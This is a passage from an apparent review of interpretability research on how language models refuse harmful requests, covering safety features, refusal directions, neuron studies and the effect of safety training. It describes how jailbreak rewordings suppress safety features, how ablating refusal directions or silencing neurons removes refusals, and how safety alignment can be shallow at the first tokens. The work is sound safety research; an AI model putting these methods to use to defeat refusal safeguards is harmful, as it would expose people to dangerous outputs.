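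|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Suppression increased for 19 of the 20 features that weakened, but for only two of the ten that became more active. In Qwen3-8B, one feature's activation fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while suppression of it rose 3.3-fold. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, where a feature's activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9 as suppression quadrupled.

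This is a strong association, as one would expect if jailbreaks suppress safety features. But the ratios don't establish Swain and Dutta's further claim that the attack holds the six Qwen3-8B features down "rather than ceasing to drive them". The feature that fell to 19.9 lost 24.2 units of activation. A 3.3-fold rise in suppression adds 2.3 times its original strength. That increase would account for the whole loss if suppression began at about 10.5, but if it began at 3, the increase would be only 6.9, and most of the loss would have to come from the request driving the feature less strongly. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the total positive contributions to the feature before and after rewording.

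In Gemma 2 2B, more suppression did not always mean less activity. Suppression rose by 3.2 to 6.6 times for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt, while five became more active and two did not change. Reworded prompts tend to be longer and more elaborate, so they may activate many additional features, some of which happen to suppress any given feature. Swain and Dutta attribute the three largest rises to the base model's tendency to continue text, since longer prompts activate features that track document structure.

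The comparison also includes only rewordings that worked. If failed rewordings weakened the same features just as much, the weakening would not explain why the others succeeded. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing requests the model stopped refusing with requests it still refused.

All these suppression figures come from transcoders, which only approximate the model's MLPs. The connection weights are also fixed, so they can't capture everything that happens between two features on a particular prompt. The pairs all come from one method of rewording, and Swain and Dutta leave open whether other jailbreaks, or larger models, behave the same way.

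### How much weakening is enough

A jailbreak can succeed while safety features remain active. The feature whose activation fell the most kept 20% of it in Qwen3-1.7B and 45% in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma 3 4B, the most critical feature became 16% more active on the reworded prompts, and the model still complied.

If refusal depends on a total, the weakening is "just enough" when the total falls below the boundary, even if some features strengthen. On the invented logistic curve, the model will probably answer a prompt whose score falls from 9 to 5, although the prompt keeps more than half of its score.

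The loss of about half of the feature in Qwen3-8B is unlikely to explain the successful jailbreaks by itself. Removing the feature completely turned only 54% of refusals into harmful answers, so halving it should usually have a smaller effect.

Nobody has measured how far below the boundary the reworded prompts were. The procedure may also make partial weakening look more typical than it is, because it stops at the first rewording that gets an answer and so tends to select prompts that only just work.

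### Strengthening the suppressors

The compared prompts differ in wording as well as in how much a safety feature is suppressed. To isolate the effect of suppression, Swain and Dutta left refused prompts unchanged and increased the activations of the feature's suppressors.

| Change | Safety feature's activation | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors, small increase | −24% | 9% |
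| Suppressors, medium increase | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors, large increase | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features in the same layers, large increase | −6% | 5% |

Both effects grew with the strength of the suppressors, and random features had much less effect. Even the largest increase in suppressor strength turned at most 29% of the refusals into compliance, so Swain and Dutta's conclusion that suppressing a safety feature is sufficient to produce compliance holds only for those cases.

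The suppressors may also do more than weaken one safety feature. A feature for fiction, for example, could weaken several safety features at once and make a story-like reply more likely. Researchers could measure how much of the effect depends on weakening the one feature by strengthening its suppressors while holding it at its normal level. If the model still complied as often as it did when the feature was allowed to weaken, that weakening would not explain the compliance.

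### Why restoring one feature rarely restores refusal

Restoring a suppressed feature rarely undid a jailbreak, though it might be expected to if the suppression caused the jailbreak to succeed. When Swain and Dutta set single features in Gemma 2 2B back to their activation on the original prompt, the model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). Weakening the suppressors made the features more active but did not reliably bring back refusal either.

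According to Swain and Dutta, this happens because refusal depends on many features together, so losing any one can stop it, but restoring one can't make up for the loss of the others. A simple total behaves the same way. Suppose five features each contribute 2 to a refusal score and the threshold is 9. The total is 10, so the model refuses. Removing one feature lowers the total to 8, and the model answers. A rewording that halves all five lowers it to 5, and restoring one feature raises it only to 6, so the model still answers. The example leaves out backup features, which would make removing a single feature less effective.

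However, the 14.8% figure makes the test look stronger than it is. Only three of the ten features had become less active on the reworded prompts. Resetting those three to their original activation raised them and restored refusal in 10% to 25% of cases. Five others had become more active, so resetting them lowered their activation on average. One of these had risen from 1.3 to 24.3, and resetting it restored refusal in 30% of cases, the highest rate. A ninth feature had the same average activation before and after rewording, but resetting it restored refusal in 10% of cases. Some of the 27 reversals may therefore have little to do with restoring a suppressed feature.

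Restoring more of the model's internal state has worked better. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those from a prompt without the role-play scenario. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points on requests held out for testing. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect.

They also shifted the whole activation just before the reply towards the average activation for requests without the scenario. This reduced harmful answers in all four models, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The shift restored both a general tendency to refuse and whatever the framing had weakened.

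## Do these activations cause refusal or only accompany it?

A sceptic could accept every experiment on neurons, directions and features and still doubt that they normally produce refusal.

Researchers usually look for safety neurons and refusal directions by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, but the two groups of requests also differ in topic, wording and style. An activation that responds to words about weapons will differ between the groups even if it has no effect on whether the model refuses.

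Changing the activation is a better test than observing it alongside refusal, but a strong change can push a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Its behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally works. Even a small, precise change shows only that the activation can affect refusal, and the model may usually refuse because of something else.

### Harm, wording and grammar

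A 2026 forum post makes an extreme version of the argument about prompts, claiming that the refusal direction tracks grammar rather than danger. Its author wrote 20 sets of four short texts: a command and a statement about something harmful, such as a bomb, and a matching command and statement about something harmless, such as a candle. In nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, whether a text was a command or a statement affected the score far more than whether its content was harmful (effect sizes of 0.64 and 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1).

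The evidence is much weaker than the claim. The author built the direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", using activations averaged over all the tokens of a text. Arditi and colleagues compared whole requests at the tokens just before the reply and chose the direction with the greatest effect on refusal, so the two directions could be quite different. A statement that bombs are explosive devices also contains no request to refuse. Commands and statements could easily get different scores even on a direction that controls refusal.

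The calculation may also have removed the signal. The author used the first principal component of the differences within pairs, which is the line along which those differences vary most. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is what the pairs have in common and what a difference of means keeps.

In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one. The author calls this result inverted, but also interprets a high score as resemblance to an ordinary, helpful instruction, in which case harmful requests should score lower. The author did not test whether changing the direction changes refusals, but correctly points out that common sets of harmful prompts consist almost entirely of commands, so they can't show how much a direction depends on grammar.

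*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a more careful experiment that separates harm from alarming words. The word list and labels were fixed before any results were seen. Qwen2.5 1.5B received 120 prompts of each of four kinds: harmful and harmless requests, with and without alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words and 8% of those without. It refused every harmful request, so the experiment could not detect a small effect of wording on those. SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often, refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% without them, but only 12% of harmless requests with alarming words.

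Wording therefore has some effect, but harmfulness seems to have a larger one. The main weakness is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so they may differ in other ways too.

The same author had earlier found a similarity of only about 0.1 between a direction for harmful content and a direction for refusal, and concluded that refusal depends on a separate feature. The author withdrew that conclusion after finding that refusals of harmless but alarming prompts had lowered the similarity. Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported a similar figure for Llama 2, but their evidence is stronger because they also tested both directions by steering.

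Topic is easier to rule out as the main explanation. Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts that were not about safety as safety requests on the same topics. The directions they got from the rewritten prompts produced more safety refusals in all three cases they tried. They conclude that their directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

### Five tests of cause

If removing an activation stops refusal, the model may depend on that activation to refuse, but general damage to the model can also stop refusal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) disabled randomly chosen parts of Llama 3.1 8B, and its refusal rate on hateful requests fell from about 49% to 27%. Backup features can also keep a refusal going after an activation that contributes to it is removed, which can make that activation seem irrelevant.

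Raising an activation tests whether it can cause refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), raising one group of 250 features in Gemma 2 9B made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, and raising another made it refuse 7. One group made the model warn that learning a language could be dangerous, while the other made it reply that a language model can't personally learn or experience things. These effects are small, but raising random features by a similar amount caused no refusals in 150 trials. Raising the features further might cause more refusals, but it would be less informative, because a large enough increase makes a model's output independent of the prompt.

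Random controls test whether the effect is specific to the chosen activation. They need to match the real change in size and location, but even then they can be a weak test, because a random direction barely affects the refusal score. A direction that separates two ordinary topics would be a stricter control.

In a model that had begun to comply with harmful requests, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* restored refusal every time by replacing the activations at the start of the reply with the average for harmful prompts. One of the paper's most informative controls used the average for harmless prompts instead, and this also restored refusal every time. The replacement therefore seems to have worked by interrupting the reply rather than by supplying information about harm.

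If removing these activations changes refusal but leaves the model's other abilities intact, general damage is a less likely explanation for the change. Arditi and colleagues found that their models kept most of their test scores without the refusal direction. They contrast this with earlier work in which zeroing selected neurons changed refusal but had unclear effects on overall performance.

Interventions can't show whether an activation affects refusal without intervention. If it does, natural changes in the activation should predict natural changes in refusal, as Epifantsev and colleagues found for refusal scores in Llama 3.1 8B. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports a closer link in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, based on 108 sets of prompts that each phrased the same content three ways. In layers 50 to 55 of 64, a random refused prompt scored higher along a refusal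 direction than a random unrefused one more than 99% of the time.

The activations distinguished the three phrasings almost perfectly even in the first layer, but they predicted refusal well only in much later layers. So the fact that activations separate two kinds of prompt is poor evidence that the difference between the prompts affects refusal. Even an activation that predicts refusal very well may not cause it, because the activation could merely result from a decision to refuse.

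The table compares studies on the five tests. A dash means that a study skipped the test or that the test is not central to its case, not that the study failed it.

| Study and what it changed or measured | Removal stops refusal | Addition produces refusal | Random controls have little effect | Other abilities survive | Natural changes predict refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues: one direction | Yes | Yes | – | Mostly | For one jailbreak |
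| Wollschläger and colleagues: trained directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | – |
| Chen and colleagues: MLP neurons | – | Yes, judged by safer replies | Yes | Yes | – |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues: rows and columns of weights | Yes | Only through training | Yes | Mostly | – |
| Liu and colleagues: 50 late neurons | Rarely | Yes, for six prompts | Yes | – | – |
| Swain and Dutta: single features | Often | Rarely | Yes | – | Partly |
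| Eswar and colleagues: rows of weights | – | Yes, by disabling opposing rows | Yes, in one model | Not mathematics | – |
| Epifantsev and colleagues: refusal scores | – | – | – | – | Clearly in one of two models |
| Xu and colleagues: whole states and a refusal direction | Yes | Yes, in selected cases | Yes | – | Yes |

Across these studies, the evidence is strongest for directions in the residual stream. But the studies used different models and different ways of finding a direction, so a direction that passes a test in one study may not pass it in another. For neurons, there is much less evidence that natural changes in their activity predict which prompts a model will refuse.

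### Dormant pathways

An intervention can have the expected effect without using the pathway that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, x. The network has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and combines them:

output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value = x

Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first has no effect, and the second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

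Suppose one run has an input of 1 and hidden values (1, 0, 1), and another has an input of 5 and hidden values (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first, along a direction that weights the first two values equally, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying only the third value would also make the output 5. The patch used a difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. Anyone who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the first two values normally carry the input to the output.

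Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and had to supply the name "Mary". Earlier research found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little to this task, yet they trained a direction in that MLP's activations that seemed to carry the order of the two names. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

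The table shows how far patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot affect the MLP's output, yet removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect. Patching the whole MLP even slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name. The residual-stream direction had a large effect in all three tests.

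Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these results reflect how networks spread information over many units and are not illusions. They show that the test can reject the tiny network's third value, the one that carries the input. Lowering the second value by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third value's direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, patching from an input of 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the MLP patches changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure.

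Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a shift of almost half is large for one component, because several components usually share a signal. The reply shows that removing the disconnected part can give false alarms, but it does less to explain why patching the whole MLP failed. Two parts of the MLP could both carry the order of the names and cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. They found directions with the same kind of effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

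A refusal direction computed from averages is less prone to this problem than a trained one. A dormant value is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so it adds nothing to the difference of means. In the tiny network, the difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), where the 0 is the dormant position. Training can select a dormant value because it favors any direction that changes the output.

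Copying the activations of only some of a layer's neurons carries a similar risk. If two neurons' effects normally cancel, copying only one neuron's activation creates an effect that copying both would not. Copying the whole layer's activations as well would help detect this.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the layer where a model stores a fact is the natural place to change it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

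To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, such as Paris, which made the model less likely to give the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Separately, they edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a false answer, and measured how much more likely that answer became.

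Knowing where a fact was located in the model was almost no help in deciding where to edit it. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between location and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well the edits worked at almost every layer. Success averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for location to explain. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was in the edited layer. The edit may work through a dormant pathway instead. Makelov and colleagues show that this kind of weight edit is often nearly equivalent to changing an MLP's activations along one line,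 so it can work in an MLP that does not normally supply the fact.

Hase and colleagues studied facts rather than refusals, but their result is a reason to be careful about concluding that refusal is located in a set of neurons just because changing those neurons changes refusal. Changing many other sets might have the same effect.

### Comparing ways to choose neurons

Eswar and colleagues at Lexsi Labs tested this possibility for refusal. They compared several ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row computes one output number. They first checked in five models whether seven rankings could identify the rows that matter for predicting ordinary text.

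In Llama 3.1 8B, ranking rows by average activity gave nearly the same order with 8 samples of text as with 128 (a correlation of 0.994). But disabling the lowest-ranked 30% of rows left the model barely able to predict text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 139,874, compared with 98 when the rows were ranked by integrated gradients, which estimates each row's effect on the output. Because a ranking can be consistent and still be wrong, the overlap of more than 95% between Chen and colleagues' lists of neurons is weaker evidence for their account than the finding that random neurons did not make the model safer.

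To study refusal in four chat models, Eswar and colleagues estimated how much each row favoured openings that comply over openings that refuse, and compared the estimates for matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then disabled rows that favoured compliance mainly on harmful prompts. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests after they disabled these rows, and after they instead disabled the same number of random rows in each layer.

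| Subject of the harmful requests | Chosen rows disabled | Random rows disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows matters, not just the choice of layers. But two ranking methods that both made the models refuse shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows. Different sets of rows can therefore produce refusal, and finding one doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether any set is necessary.

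The method also affects where the rows appear to be. In Llama 3.1 8B, 77.6% of the top rows from one method were in the matrices that feed the MLP's activations, and about 15% were in attention. In Llama 2, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found most of the safety neurons in attention. Besides using different models, one study looked for parts whose removal produces refusal, while the other looked for parts that are active on harmful prompts.

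The low over-refusal reported in the paper's abstract holds only for the matched harmless prompts. On a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, over-refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. The edits for medical and legal requests needed so many rows that mathematics scores fell to about zero for some methods.

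It is also unclear how much of the effect is a change in the opening words of replies. Eswar and colleagues chose rows for their effect on those words and used a classifier that is sensitive to how refusals are worded. They argue that a purely superficial change is unlikely because the method also worked on 45 new categories of harmful request. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model that had learned to open its replies with a refusal could do so in new categories too. Judging the whole reply would be a better check.

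### Restoring one feature or a whole state

Swain and Dutta rarely restored refusal by resetting one feature, as one would expect if refusal depends on many features together. Xu and colleagues copied the model's whole internal state from refused prompts into its runs on their unrefused counterparts, and refusal returned in 12 of 13 selected cases. Copying a whole state restores every feature in it at the right strength, including backup features and those nobody has identified.

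When copying a state produces refusal, we know the state contained enough to produce it, but not which part mattered. The result is also less informative in layers closer to the output. In the last layer, copying the final token's state guarantees the same probabilities for the first word of the reply, whatever features the state contains.

Adding the difference between two states is more informative than replacing one with the other, because researchers can compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes this comparison for Qwen2.5 1.5B, using harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. Adding the harm direction alone restored refusal for 42% of new requests, compared with 13% for random directions. Adding the full average difference between refusing and complying states restored it for 74%, while a random change of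 the same size restored none. The full difference raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

The full difference must therefore contain something besides the harm direction that helps produce refusal. Restoring larger and larger groups of features, with matched random groups as controls, would show how much of the whole state a model needs before it refuses again.

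## Did safety training create these activations?

An activation that causes refusal in a chat model may have existed before the model's safety training. A base model has had no chat or safety training, but it has learned from much text about crime, weapons and people who decline to help. Safety training might build a new refusal mechanism, connect the model's existing knowledge of harm to refusal, or mainly change the opening words of replies.

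| What safety training does | What the base model should be like | What should differ in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a new mechanism | Nothing in its activations can produce refusal | It has neurons or directions with no counterpart in the base model |
| Connects knowledge of harm to refusal | Its activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but this rarely leads to refusal | A similar harm signal now leads to refusal |
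| Changes the opening words | It behaves safely once someone supplies the start of a refusal | Its predictions differ from the base model's mostly at the first few tokens |

### Refusal in base models

A base model only continues text, so researchers measure refusal by presenting each request as part of a conversation with an assistant. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 harmful requests. On average, three base models refused 48% of them, and their chat versions refused 90%.

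Some of these base models may have learned refusal from chat models. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may include its replies. Readers of the post also pointed out that Qwen's developers put instruction examples into the pretraining data of their next model, Qwen2. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations.

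According to a comment on the post, another base model, Pythia 12B, refused only 13% of harmful requests, but refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. Base models therefore seem to refuse partly because a refusal is a plausible thing for such an assistant to say.

Kissane and colleagues also transferred refusal directions between models. Adding the direction to the Gemma and Qwen base models raised their refusal rates on harmful requests above 88%, whether the direction came from the base or the chat version. Ablating the direction stopped nearly all of these base models' refusals. In the LLaMA 1 base model, adding a direction produced refusals, but ablation did not prevent refusals.

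Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, from base to chat. The table shows how often the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused after they removed or added directions from different models. The fine-tuned model in the third row was trained from the same base model, but only with supervised fine-tuning and on a different dataset.

| Source of the direction | Refusals of harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
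|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the chat model, while a direction that separates true from false statements worked about equally well whether it came from the base or the chat model. Du and colleagues conclude that training after the base stage preserves the truthfulness direction but changes the refusal direction. Still, the base model's refusal direction made the fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so some of it carries over.

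The two studies are compatible, because Du and colleagues report the same poor transfer from base to chat in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Those base models can already refuse when their activations are moved along the chat model's direction, but harmful requests do not seem to have a strong tendency to move them that way. Safety training would then need to strengthen that tendency, which is closer to connecting existing mechanisms than to building new ones.

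Labunets compared public versions of OLMo 2 1B from successive stages of training. Ablating the refusal direction did almost nothing in the base model. It worked after supervised fine-tuning and worked better after the later stages, although the direction hardly changed between them. The mechanism seems to appear during fine-tuning, but the base model refused too little for ablation to show whether it already had a usable direction. Adding the later direction to the base model would be a better test.

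### Similar layers but different neurons

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared eight pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they silenced the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They tested the chat models twice, with neurons found from a larger and a smaller set of prompts. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused before and after silencing.

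| Model | Chat, larger set | Chat, smaller set | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90 → 34 | 43 → 20 | 2 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 → 47 | 58 → 26 | 4 → 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 → 34 | 89 → 5 | 4 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 → 18 | 73 → 12 | 12 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93 → 12 | 97 → 26 | 5 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 → 58 | 93 → 34 | 14 → 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87 → 2 | 83 → 13 | 20 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 → 8 | 66 → 5 | 35 → 21 |

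With the larger set, refusals in the chat models fell by 32 to 85 percentage points. Herring and colleagues report that changing the neurons in the base models altered the content of replies but not refusal. For instance, the Llama 3.2 1B base model repeated the question when asked about picking a lock. With the neurons silenced, it described lock picking as a skill people can learn. Doubling the neurons' activity changed the subject to padlocks, whereas the same change in the chat model produced a firmer refusal.

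*Model Neuroscience*, Nous Research's own summary of the work, describes a structure that already exists in the base model and that alignment training connects to a "behavioral gate".

The refusal figures are less reliable than they look. The unmodified Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of the requests in one test and 43% in the other. The choice of neurons can't affect an unmodified model, so this gap can't come from the smaller set of prompts used to find neurons, which is how Herring and colleagues explain such differences. They also counted refusals by phrase matching. When a judge model scored how much replies helped with the harmful request, silencing the neurons raised the scores by an average of 31% for Qwen but only 6% for Llama. Many of the Llama models' replies may have lost their refusal phrases without becoming much more harmful, as happened when Liu and colleagues ablated the late neurons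 in Qwen3-4B.

The contrast with base models is also less clear than Herring and colleagues suggest. Most of the base models rarely refused in the first place, so silencing the neurons could not reduce their refusals by much. The largest model in each family refused more often than the smaller ones, and in those models silencing the neurons did reduce refusals, from 12% to 3% in Llama and from 35% to 21% in Qwen.

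The "structure" that the base and chat models share is mostly in which layers hold the top neurons, and few of the individual neurons are the same. In Llama 3.2 1B, 82% of the base model's top 200 neurons and 87% of the chat model's were in the last three layers, but the two lists had only 17 neurons in common. Random lists from those layers would share about one, so the overlap is more than chance, but fine-tuning still replaced most of the list. In Qwen2.5 3B, the lists shared 28 neurons.

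The late position isn't specific to harm either. When Herring and colleagues looked for neurons using questions about capital cities or sentences about grammar, the neurons they found clustered in the same layers. Ranking neurons by the raw difference in activation may favour layers where activations are large.

### How harm directions develop

In a report they describe as exploratory, Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with many public intermediate checkpoints. At each of 39 checkpoints, they computed a difference of means for each of seven kinds of harmful prompt, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime.

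Even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, the directions scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. This is probably because the two sets of prompts used different words, which even a random network represents differently. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the figure fell to between 60% and 80% at early checkpoints, then rose again with training. So a base model may not recognise harm even if its activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

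Steering experiments give better evidence. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added each to the finished chat model. The earliest directions either made its output incoherent or failed to control refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards changed refusal modestly in the expected way, and directions taken after fine-tuning changed it much more. The chat model therefore seems to use something related to harm that existed well before safety training.

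Maruyama and Pace suggest that alignment makes the model more sensitive to these directions. Their experiment can't show this, because they steered the same finished model every time. A direction from a later checkpoint may work better just because that checkpoint's activations are more like the finished model's. To measure sensitivity, they would need to add the same direction to different checkpoints.

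The directions for different kinds of harm never merged into one. The direction for privacy violation stayed the furthest from the rest, though it moved closer during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore bring together kinds of harm that the base model represents more separately.

Pretraining text can also affect how well refusal survives later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of one partly trained OLMo 2 1B model on different text for a short final period of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and criticism of those replies. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the two refused about equally often. Training on general preference data then lowered refusals by 32.2 points in the first copy and 24.0 in the second.

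The safety text helped only when it came last, and the benefit nearly vanished when it made up a tiny share of the model's training text. Lu and colleagues did not trace the difference to particular activations, but two models with the same refusal rate can evidently produce refusals in different ways, depending on their training before fine-tuning.

### From particular harms to harmful requests

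Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic give the most detailed account of how a chat model might connect knowledge of harm to refusal. They traced the features behind refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model would advertise either product alone, so refusing this request required the knowledge that mixing them produces a toxic gas.

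Lindsey and colleagues found two groups of connected features across 200 harmful prompts. The first responds to particular dangerous subjects, such as software backdoors, and is active mostly in ordinary text like that used for pretraining. The second responds to many kinds of harmful request, usually where a human is talking to an assistant. Features in the first group activate those in the second, which lead to refusal. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines them into a general signal for harmful requests.

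They also found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionary only on pretraining text. This is limited support, because a dictionary learns features that are common in its training text, and refusals by an assistant are rare in pretraining text. Lindsey and colleagues did not compare Claude with its own base model either, so their account of when the connections formed remains a hypothesis.

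A different kind of refusal, declining to answer questions about unknown people, also depends on the conversation format. When given an unfinished sentence about which sport an unknown person plays, the model completed it with "pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a conversation, the model responded that it could not find a record of the person. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. Here too, fine-tuning appears to have tied a response to the assistant's role, though the features for familiar names may well come from pretraining.

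### The first few words of the reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the main case that safety training changes little beyond the opening of a reply. They had a base model start its replies with one of the stock phrases that open most chat models' refusals. The table shows how often replies to 330 harmful requests were harmful.

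| Model | No opening supplied | Opening "I cannot" | Opening "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 68.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B base | 85.4% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B chat | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Starting a response with a few words of refusal makes the base models nearly as safe as the chat models, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore succeed just by making those opening words more likely.

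To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured how much the chat and base models disagree about each next token of a harmful answer, using KL divergence:

divergence = sum over tokens of chat probability × log(chat probability / base probability)

Suppose there are only two possible next words. If the chat model gives the first a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, it is 0.02. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The chat models also became far more likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

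Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful start, so it gets little training in recovering from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theoretical reason. A base model tends to continue a text consistently with how it began. Under the paper's assumptions, this leaves little training signal at later tokens, so repeated training still mostly changes the early ones.

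More recent training methods have more effect on later parts of the reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start, which increased the divergence at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess a request before it answers, and training affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision. Shallow safety therefore seems to result from particular training methods rather than from safety training in general.

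A model with shallow safety may still represent harm internally even when the difference in predicted words is small. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant into the middle of a reply. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the replies got longer. Activations at the reply's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. The model can evidently represent harm long after the opening without using that representation to stop.

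The opening words may also help explain where the refusal direction comes from. Labunets calculated how one training step on the first word of a refusal would change OLMo 2's activations. In a middle layer, the average change pointed along the refusal direction, while the changes from training on random English words or harmful answers pointed the opposite way. So training that targets an opening word can also shape an internal direction many layers earlier. However, Labunets used a finished model, so the calculations show what more training would do rather than what the original training did.

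In another experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions. Ablating a single direction reduced these refusals too. A model that can already refuse can apparently extend refusal to a subject unrelated to harm.

### A separate mechanism for harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found evidence that safety training changes the parts of a model that produce harmful answers, not only the opening words of its answers. They identified and disabled individual weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

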